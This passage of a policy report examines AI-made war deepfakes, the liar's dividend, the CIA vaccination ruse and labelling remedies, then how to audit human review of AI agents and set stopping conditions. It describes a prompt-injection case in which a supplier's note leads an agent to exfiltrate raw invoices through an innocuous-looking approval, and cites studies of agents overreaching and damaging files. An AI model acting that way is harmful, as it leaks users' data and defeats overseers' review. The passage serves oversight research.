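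Cyabra is also unclear about what people were viewing. It describes its 37,000 posts in one place as AI-generated or manipulated, and in another only as promoting Iran's narrative, which a genuine video of a missile launch could also do. It attributes about 18 million "potential views", roughly an eighth of the total, to fake accounts, so most of the audience apparently came through accounts that Cyabra did not class as fake.

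A view usually means only that a video began to play. One person can account for dozens of views, and some viewers know the video is fake. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* points out that some wartime AI content is obviously fake and pushes a worldview without trying to fool anyone. Suppose each viewer watched ten of the posts, so that 145 million views came from 14.5 million people. The posts misled 2.9 million people if one in five viewers came to believe something false, but only 29,000 if one in 500 did. Cyabra did not measure belief, so we can't tell from its figures which estimate is closer. Researchers would need to ask people who saw the carrier videos, and similar people who didn't, whether the ship had been hit.

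View counts do show how many chances a fake had to mislead people, and a fake can sometimes cause harm even if only a few believe it. A false clip of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames circulated while residents feared real missile attacks. Even if only one viewer in a thousand had fled, some of those people could have driven into danger.

### Disbelief of genuine evidence

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

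Participants read about a real politician's offensive or embarrassing remark, or in two of the experiments sometimes watched the politician make it. In most of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to see either no response or an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

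Both versions of the false denial helped the politician when people read a written report. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read the story and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false denial. When people watched a video, the denials did not clearly help in three of four tests. The exception was the denial that blamed opponents, which helped in an experiment run just after the 2022 elections.

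In the earlier experiments, the false claims raised support for the politician without clearly reducing belief in the scandal, so higher support does not prove that people disbelieved the evidence. In the last experiment, which used a more precise question, the false claims reduced belief from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. A single false claim did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence.

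A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 participants in a German sample, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 after an apology. They were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

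The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. An apology confirms the misconduct, so part of the gap that Grohmann and colleagues found may be the penalty for confessing. Their own analysis supports this reading, since only about a sixth of the gain came through greater suspicion of the video. They, too, found no direct effect on trust in the media. Neither team used war footage, and a general who denies a filmed airstrike may be harder to believe than a politician who denies a slurred speech, particularly if there are witnesses and physical damage.

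Evidence from actual wars is more relevant but less controlled. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey et al., 2023) analysed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes from the first seven months of 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Much of the misinformation in them consisted of people calling genuine media deepfakes. Some users claimed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The study shows that such disbelief exists but not how common it is, because people who tweet about deepfakes are an unusual group.

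In the 2026 war, some accounts made up technical evidence to discredit real photographs. The Cipher Brief describes coloured heatmaps that supposedly proved that press photographs of a strike site in Tehran were AI-generated. Experts who examined them found that they made no sense. In another case, a fake research institute ran a forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original photograph, which made the result meaningless. Its false conclusion drew over 600,000 views.

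The Cipher Brief concludes that Iran's main aim was to destroy people's ability to know what had happened, more than to persuade them of anything. This goes beyond the evidence, because two of the three narratives that Cyabra identified were simply that Iran was winning or had powerful weapons. The third fits the conclusion better. After Central Command released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes, accounts claimed that the planes were decoys painted on the runway.

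Gabon is the usual example of disbelief with serious political consequences. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At New Year his government released a video address in which he looked stiff and unnatural. Some opponents called it a deepfake, though later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. On 7 January 2019, soldiers tried to seize power.

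Schiff, Schiff and Bueno write that the deepfake allegation helped to spur the coup attempt. It may have, but the soldiers said in their broadcast that the address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job, and a genuine video of a sick man could have the same effect. The government's secrecy about his health had probably already made people suspicious, and the possibility of a deepfake gave them another reason to reject the video.

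### When doubt becomes reasonable

A viewer can reasonably doubt genuine footage when fakes are common, even if a detector has not flagged it. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips. If 2 per cent of 10,000 clips are fake, the detector misses 20 of the 200 fakes and leaves 9,310 genuine clips unflagged, so about 0.2 per cent of unflagged clips are fake. If half the clips are fake, it misses 500 fakes and leaves 4,750 genuine clips unflagged, so about 9.5 per cent of unflagged clips are fake.

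In general, if p is the share of clips that are fake:

P(fake, given no flag) = 0.10p / [0.10p + 0.95(1 − p)]

| Share of all clips that are fake | Chance that an unflagged clip is fake | Chance that a flagged clip is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 73% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. When fakes are common, people have good reason to be less sure of the genuine clips that pass the test. When fakes are rare, most of the clips it flags are genuine, and an official can use a false flag to dismiss a real recording. The calculation assumes the detector's error rates are fixed, but people who make fakes will try to find the kinds it misses.

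The share of footage that is fake, p, depends on where an approving authority allows the fakes to go. A hundred fabricated clips would barely change p on a platform with millions of videos, but they could easily make up half the footage from one village on the day of a battle. An investigator looking for war crimes there would then have to doubt all the footage.

Some researchers think the general alarm is overstated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that a larger supply of falsehoods need not increase consumption, because anyone who wants them can already find plenty and most people see few. They added that better-looking fakes may bring little advantage, since a real photograph with a false caption already works well, and that personalised messages still have to reach their targets. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than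 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the argument, as does Citizen Lab's judgment that an AI-enabled campaign urging Iranians to revolt in 2025 drew limited organic engagement.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary politics, where people hold settled views and follow familiar news sources, but less so about the first hours of a war. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* observes that demand for credible information then exceeds supply, and that false content circulates in the gap. The technology has also advanced. According to The Cipher Brief, European fact-checkers described the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran as the first major conflict in which generative AI produced more misinformation than older methods did.

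Simon, Altay and Mercier were mainly answering fears about false belief. Even if they are right that few people fall for fakes, a government that makes them may damage trust. The persuasion experiments on AI-written messages don't show whether this happens either, because they measured whether readers changed their opinions, not whether they later rejected something true.

### Vaccination in Pakistan after the CIA's ruse

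The strongest evidence on institutional trust comes from the CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan, which did not involve AI. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, hoping to collect DNA from children in bin Laden's suspected compound. The health workers Afridi hired did not know the purpose. After The Guardian revealed the ruse in July 2011, the Taliban spread propaganda that vaccinators were spies and that polio drops would sterilise Muslims.

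The economists Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated the effect by comparing children by date of birth and district. For polio, they treated children born after July 2011 as fully exposed to the news, because their parents had not yet decided on a first dose. They compared these children with those born more than three months before the disclosure, most of whose parents had already decided. The main comparison left out children born in between. They then checked whether the difference between the two groups was larger in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008.

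For example, if vaccination fell from 50 to 48 per cent in a district with few Islamist voters, and from 50 to 38 per cent in one with many, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, or 10 percentage points. The method removes changes that affected the whole country equally. It relies on the assumption that the districts would otherwise have followed similar paths, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no sign of diverging trends before the disclosure.

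Their sample contained 18,795 young children in 115 districts. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination card. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent of their original level in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th. In slides from 2020, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated that the polio vaccination rate fell by about 6 percentage points for each standard deviation of Islamist support, from a base of 42 per cent. A summary they wrote for the Cato Institute estimates a fall of 9 to 13 per cent per standard deviation for several vaccines, compared with 12 to 20 per cent in the later paper, so the size of the effect depends partly on the analysis.

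Several findings suggest that vaccination fell because parents lost trust, and not just because fewer vaccines were available. Vaccination drives did not become rarer in the more Islamist districts, and parents there also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors. The fall was larger for girls, which matches the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise them. However, the study can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban propaganda that exploited it. Because it compares districts, it also can't measure how far vaccination fell across Pakistan as a whole.

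Violence is a rival explanation. Medical Xpress' *Islamist insurgency strongly influences where polio occurs* (2015) describes research across many countries that linked insurgency to polio cases after 2011, possibly as a reaction to counterinsurgency methods. Violence may explain part of the later spread of polio. It explains the fall in vaccination less well, because Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann studied children born before attackers began killing vaccinators in July 2012, and their data exclude the tribal areas where many of the attacks occurred.

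When the CIA used a vaccination programme as cover in Pakistan, local health workers lost parents' trust and children went without vaccines. An approving authority should therefore ask which institution an operation imitates, as well as which one runs it. After protests from the deans of twelve public health schools, the White House announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. AI makes it much easier to imitate a doctor's voice or a charity's video appeal, but a command could adopt a similar ban on imitating medical and relief organisations without waiting for a study of AI-made imitations.

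### Labels, provenance records and correction

Labels on AI-made content are the simplest remedy for false belief, but they can also make people doubt true content. In a 2024 experiment with nearly 5,000 American and British participants, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that putting warnings on only some false headlines made people more likely to believe the others. Twomey and colleagues also warn that careless labels and public-awareness campaigns may make people suspicious of genuine videos.

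Labeling a video "AI-generated" can be accurate and still mislead viewers. During the 2026 war, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he appeared to urge Iranians in Farsi to overthrow their government. He doesn't speak Farsi, and the audio was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. A viewer who saw only "AI-generated" might wrongly conclude that the message was not his. "Official statement, translated with a synthetic voice" would be more informative.

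Platforms also have to make people use labels. X said it would suspend paid creators from its revenue scheme for 90 days if they posted AI war videos without disclosing that they were made with AI, according to Particle.news' *AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms During Iran Conflict*. That may deter people who post such videos for money, but it won't deter a military unit that doesn't need the income.

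Provenance records document where genuine material came from. Under a technical standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of a file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can later check the signature with a matching public key, and a file that has been changed no longer matches its fingerprint. Each recorded edit adds a signed entry. An editor who received the Qatar satellite image could have asked the company that supposedly took it for such a record. The Decoder reports that German news outlets including Der Spiegel published AI-generated images that had reached them through an Iranian agency network. Their editors might have become suspicious if they had routinely asked for these records.

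A valid record shows where a file came from and what happened to it, but not whether the scene was staged. A missing record proves very little, because screenshots and many uploads remove it. A witness filming soldiers may also have good reason to avoid a camera whose records could help identify its owner. If courts and newspapers treated footage without a record as fake, they would dismiss some of the people with the most important evidence.

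Prompt correction can reduce both false belief and the liar's dividend. In one experiment by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, a fact-check rejecting the politician's lie removed the gain in support, although that gain was small. Correction works only if people see it and believe whoever issues it. Central Command quickly denied the false videos of its carrier on fire, and it was well placed to know the ship's condition. But it had used fake accounts to disparage Chinese vaccines during the pandemic. Nobody has measured whether that history made people less willing to accept its denial.

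All three remedies conflict with covert operations. A unit can't label a video as its own fabrication and still expect it to deceive. If a government asks platforms to label AI content but secretly exempts its own, people who discover the exemption will have reason to doubt every unlabelled clip. Forging a provenance signature would be worse than leaving one off, because it would cast doubt on genuine files signed with the same key or by the same company. An approving authority can permit unsigned decoy material on a military radio net and still refuse any forged signature.

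The hardest choice is whether to correct a fake, because sometimes only the sponsor knows that it is one. Suppose a fabricated video meant for an enemy headquarters leaks, and families start leaving a safe town because of it. Staff could stop them by admitting the video is fake, but that would expose the operation, so the officers who ran it will be tempted to wait. The approval for the operation should state when they must correct the record, including whenever civilians are in danger, and give somebody outside the operation the authority to order a correction.

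## Checking that human review works and stopping when it fails

An officer's signature shows who approved an action and when, but not whether the officer read the file, understood it or could have refused. If an officer signs 400 approvals in a shift, the signatures look the same whether the officer judged every action or none of them.

Even a careful reviewer may lack the facts needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so anyone who sees only the last request has little reason to refuse it. In a military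 case, an agent might move a hospital's records onto a server on the permitted list and then ask to restart that server.

### What a reviewer needs

| Need | What it means in practice | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The reviewer can check a claim against a source that the system neither wrote nor selected | Everything in the approval file comes from the system that wants approval |
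| Competence | The reviewer knows the network, the language or the enemy unit | The reviewer can't explain yesterday's approvals without the system's summary |
| Time | The reviewer can read the whole file before the deadline | Approvals come faster than a colleague can read the same files |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the action until somebody senior reconsiders it | Refused actions go ahead anyway, or nobody can name one that didn't |
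| No penalty for refusing | Refusing takes no more paperwork or courage than approving | Only refusals need a written defence, or people who refuse soon change jobs |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, a reviewer may approve an action very quickly because they studied it the day before. An inspector who finds one of these signs should ask questions before drawing conclusions.

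Reviewers may find it harder to get independent information. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents in its process for authorising new software. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type out "massive pages of documents". If similar tools prepared both an operation and the file justifying it, a reviewer could find that the two agreed without learning whether either was right.

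Lack of time and lack of information often occur together. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often review prevented damage, because people don't report cases where no files were damaged.

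### Experiments on automation bias

People who trust a machine too much make errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times, and then judged ten aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each.

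After most answers, participants received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People's reliance on the AI varied with how much they already knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, which is a reason to be wary of a one-hour introductory course. But the experiment compared people who already differed in background and did not test training. Its main measure also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measured reliance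 more than error.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

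Those percentages understate the problem, because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, cadets made the mistake in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. On both measures, cadets were about half as likely as civilians to make it. But cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4 per cent of trials compared with 45.1 per cent, so a course that only warns officers against trusting machines would not address this second problem.

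### How far the results apply to military staffs

The West Point result is encouraging, but training may not explain it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. The adjustment for practice scores accounts for starting skill but not for the later date.

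Neither group worked under the conditions of a headquarters. Participants made ten decisions rather than 400, and no commander was waiting for the answer. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, which are probably the greater danger for someone reading a long log. Identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile also has one right answer, which a deception plan may not have. It is reasonable to expect that officers will sometimes abandon a correct judgment for a machine's wrong one, but not that they will do so 8 per cent of the time.

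The evidence on cyber staff is closer to these military tasks, but most of it lacks error rates. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found in a user study of cybersecurity tasks that some participants dropped correct first answers when a language model gave a wrong answer in a confident tone. Others ignored correct advice because it sounded unsure or was unclear. A reviewer may therefore give more weight to the model's tone than to the evidence.

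*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked every alert from an AI assistant by hand. As the assistant proved accurate, they began to step in only when necessary. This may have been a sensible use of their time or the beginning of complacency, and an observer can't tell which until the assistant makes a serious mistake. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) had moved from fearing false alarms to fearing that they might miss attacks by relying on AI too much.

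Other analysts appear to keep more control. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to language models over ten months. They mainly wanted help interpreting data and wording reports, and made the decisions themselves. There seem to be no comparable public experiments with people who approve influence messages or deception plans. The armed forces could run them during ordinary testing, since a guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) already lists calibrated trust (trust that matches a system's real reliability) as something to test.

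### What happens when people oversee agents

An agent makes review harder because it takes many steps towards a goal. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who repeatedly approve prompts stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do a task lose the skill to judge it. The argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves operators out of practice when they most need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to notice fatigue, building in pauses and preserving their skill in the underlying work. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it gives good reasons to expect reviewers' abilities to decline in a military unit but no estimate of how fast.

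In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set restrictions beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Many aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test catches only the faults its writer thought of. An officer could make the same mistake by treating a passed automated legal check as proof that a target is lawful. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and interviews can't show how common these habits are.

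Hossain and colleagues measured errors by asking 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the decisions were about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
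| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether arranging the facts helped further is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People using the best display still approved about one in four unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe. A military reviewer who sees one harmful request in a hundred may well be less alert.

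### How many reviewers a unit needs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes one minute to review. A reviewer who works 400 minutes a day can check 400 outputs, so the unit needs 25 reviewers. If 1 per cent of the outputs are harmful and the reviewers catch 70 per cent of those, 30 harmful outputs still pass every day. A commander who finds that number too high has several choices, shown here with invented but plausible figures.

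| Choice | Reviewers | Harmful outputs that pass each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything for one minute | 25 | 30 | Tired reviewers may catch fewer |
| Halve the outputs and review each for two minutes | 25 | 10, if reviewers now catch 80% | The commander loses half the volume |
| Review only the riskiest 2,000, for two minutes each | 10 | 36, if these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones and reviewers catch 80% | Nobody sees what the sorting missed |
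| Approve limits that block outputs automatically | A few | 40, if the limits block 60 of the 100 | A gap in the limits admits the same fault every day |
| Have two people review everything separately | 50 | 9, if the second catches 70% of what the first missed | The two may share blind spots |

With the same number of staff, producing less works best here, but commanders are least likely to choose it because volume was usually the reason for buying the system.

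Reviewing actions by risk saves the most labour without giving up human review, provided the actions are sorted well. They could be sorted by Ghanem's criteria of consequence and reversibility, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes much the same pair. The prompt should also show the reviewer whether the action is reversible, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends.

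Human review of every alert can cause a cyber defence to miss more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who check a computer's alerts and are right 90 per cent of the time. When analysts could check only 12 per cent of alerts, the defence detected 97.1 per cent of attacks. When they checked every alert, false alarms fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but detection fell to 88.5 per cent because they dismissed some real attacks. These figures come from a model, not a working security centre, but they show that adding a human check can remove good decisions as well as bad ones.

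Limits work only if they determine which actions are allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. People who judged every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

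This happened because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead at the time. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. The comparison is not fully randomized, because Yan later added participants only to the rule-setting group. Still, it suggests that a list of forbidden machines will protect a hospital better than an instruction to ask when in doubt.

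The figure of 9 for two reviewers assumes that they fail on different cases. If the second reviewer catches only 30 per cent of what the first missed, 21 harmful outputs pass. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision, and ideally should use different sources. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). That paper tests whether a language model that audits code defers to another tool's assurances, as people do. An AI checker may also need to record its judgment before it sees the first system's opinion.

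### Auditing the reviewers

Planting errors is the most direct test of human review. An auditor inserts outputs with known errors and counts how many the reviewers catch, while a separate block stops those outputs from leaving the unit. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors in a day, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 57 to 83 per cent. With 25 reviewers, each sees only two planted errors, so the day's results are weak evidence about any individual. The estimated rate will be too high if the planted errors are cruder than real ones or if reviewers learn to recognise the auditor's style.

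Refusal rates are easy to collect, but they don't measure how well reviewers distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. In the staffing example, suppose reviewers refuse 70 of the 100 harmful outputs and 2 per cent (198) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Their refusal rate is about 2.7 per cent. Reviewers who refused outputs at random at the same rate would catch about three of the 100 harmful ones.

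A low refusal rate can also reflect good judgment. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 7.7 per cent of the final answers differed from those of both AI systems on the team. The teams got 81.7 per cent right, while people working alone got just over a third right, so deferring usually helped. But a long run of approvals is a poor reason to relax review. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

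Very short decision times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a ten-page target file in four seconds, but a reviewer who took ten minutes may have been doing something else. More time doesn't always mean better decisions either. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were faster with the arranged facts than with the full log, and apparently no less accurate.

The log should preserve exactly what was on the reviewer's screen, including warnings and the version of the AI model, though no log can show what the reviewer took in. The log should also record the reviewer's initial judgment. In its alert-triage experiment, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) logged each case in which a participant changed an initial judgment after reading the AI's explanation. An auditor could do the same and work out how many changes were for the better.

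Later outcomes are the best check on whether a decision was right, but they are incomplete. A refused operation has no outcome, so a wrong refusal appears to do no harm. Luck also affects outcomes, so a reckless message may harm nobody and a careful one may still get a deserter caught. Harm may also appear years later, as it did after the vaccination ruse in Pakistan. Auditors therefore need to review many decisions before they can distinguish judgment from luck.

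Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement, including the one that let through the most overreach. Auditors should not report to the commander whose operations they examine. They should also be cautious about making any single measure a target, because a unit that rewards refusals will get more of them, whether or not they are correct.

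### Conditions for stopping

The approving authority should write the stopping conditions before an operation begins and before anyone has a success to protect. The conditions should cover civilian movement, breached limits and lost contact. They should also cover the review itself, because an operation that depends on human approval has lost a safeguard if the reviewers are absent, overloaded or no longer catching errors.

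A unit could set a numerical threshold for the last condition. Suppose it plants 50 errors a day, expects reviewers to catch 70 per cent, and pauses the system if they catch fewer than 28. If reviewers still catch 70 per cent on average, this rule will stop the system by mistake on about one day in 80. If their average has fallen to 50 per cent, it will stop the system on about three days in four. A higher threshold would detect a decline sooner but cause more false stops.

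The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has a rule on stopping weapons that seems clearer than any public rule on stopping cyber operations, information operations or deception. The rule offers a choice between stopping and consulting an operator, and that choice would transfer fairly well to these tasks.

Anyone on duty who sees a stopping condition met should be able to halt the operation without asking permission. Only the approving authority should restart it, after hearing why it was stopped. This makes needless stops more likely, which may be a serious problem when troops depend on the operation. Stopping can also do harm. If a deception's radio traffic suddenly stops, the enemy may realise that the northern brigade is false while the southern attack is still exposed. The plan should therefore specify the safe condition that the system must reach when it is halted.

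| Task | What staff may still be able to stop or restore | What nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | Further actions, and systems for which staff have tested restoration | Copied data, an exposed access, harm to patients, or code on machines out of contact |
| Information operation | New posts and replies, and accounts the unit controls | What people have read, saved or already acted on |
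| Military deception | New signals and the movement of decoys | The enemy's belief, orders already carried out, or fire that a decoy has drawn |

After a halt, staff should first preserve the logs, because a restart or software update may overwrite them. They should then record who stopped the operation and why, how long the system took to stop, what had already gone out and what is still active. The approving authority and anyone who must warn an ally, an embassy or civilians need this information at once. American commands must also notify Congress of some operations within 48 hours, so they can't always wait for a full investigation. Staff should also record stops that prove unnecessary, without assigning blame, because otherwise the next person who sees a problem may hesitate to act.

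### The Pentagon's software rule as a model

The Department of War's September software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), contains one of the few concrete approval rules in this field. Under paragraph 3.6.a, each part of the department must set up a risk-based review that, at a minimum, requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to critical functions. Developers remain accountable and must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input".

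Other provisions support the rule by requiring review and testing of AI-generated code about as rigorous as that for human-written code. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, and approved AI services must allow auditing. Even where automated tests supply much of the evidence, the department must run periodic independent cyber tests to confirm the findings.

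The form would suit operations because it bases approval on what a change affects, so an officer can apply it without knowing how the model works. It also sets a minimum that local commanders may exceed but not lower. An operational version might require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a target list, to a claim that affects someone's physical safety, or to a deception story. The term "unverified input" would fit an agent's statement that a server belongs to the enemy.

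The fit is worse where an operation can't wait. Developers can leave code in a repository while they test it, and they can usually restore the previous version if it fails. A network defender may have only seconds to act, and withdrawing a message can't undo its effect once it has sent a family down the wrong road. The Pentagon's public-affairs staff work under a rule closer to this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, a separate instruction requires the department's components to plan for personnel to oversee and approve generative AI outputs before using them in information for the public. An influence unit could also require approval before use, but it would have to give up replies that the system composes and sends by itself.

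The software rule also doesn't fix some weaknesses of human review. Each part of the department designs its own review, so a commander who copied the arrangement could define "critical" narrowly to save time. Paragraph 3.6 requires training, but it doesn't set a minimum reading time, protect people who refuse to approve a change or require anyone to test the reviewers. A developer who approved a long change in four seconds wouldn't have reviewed it properly, but the approval might look like any other. An operational version of the rule should therefore make approval depend on recent evidence that the reviewers catch planted errors. If they score below the agreed level, the system should stop making changes that need approval until the approving authority has found out why.
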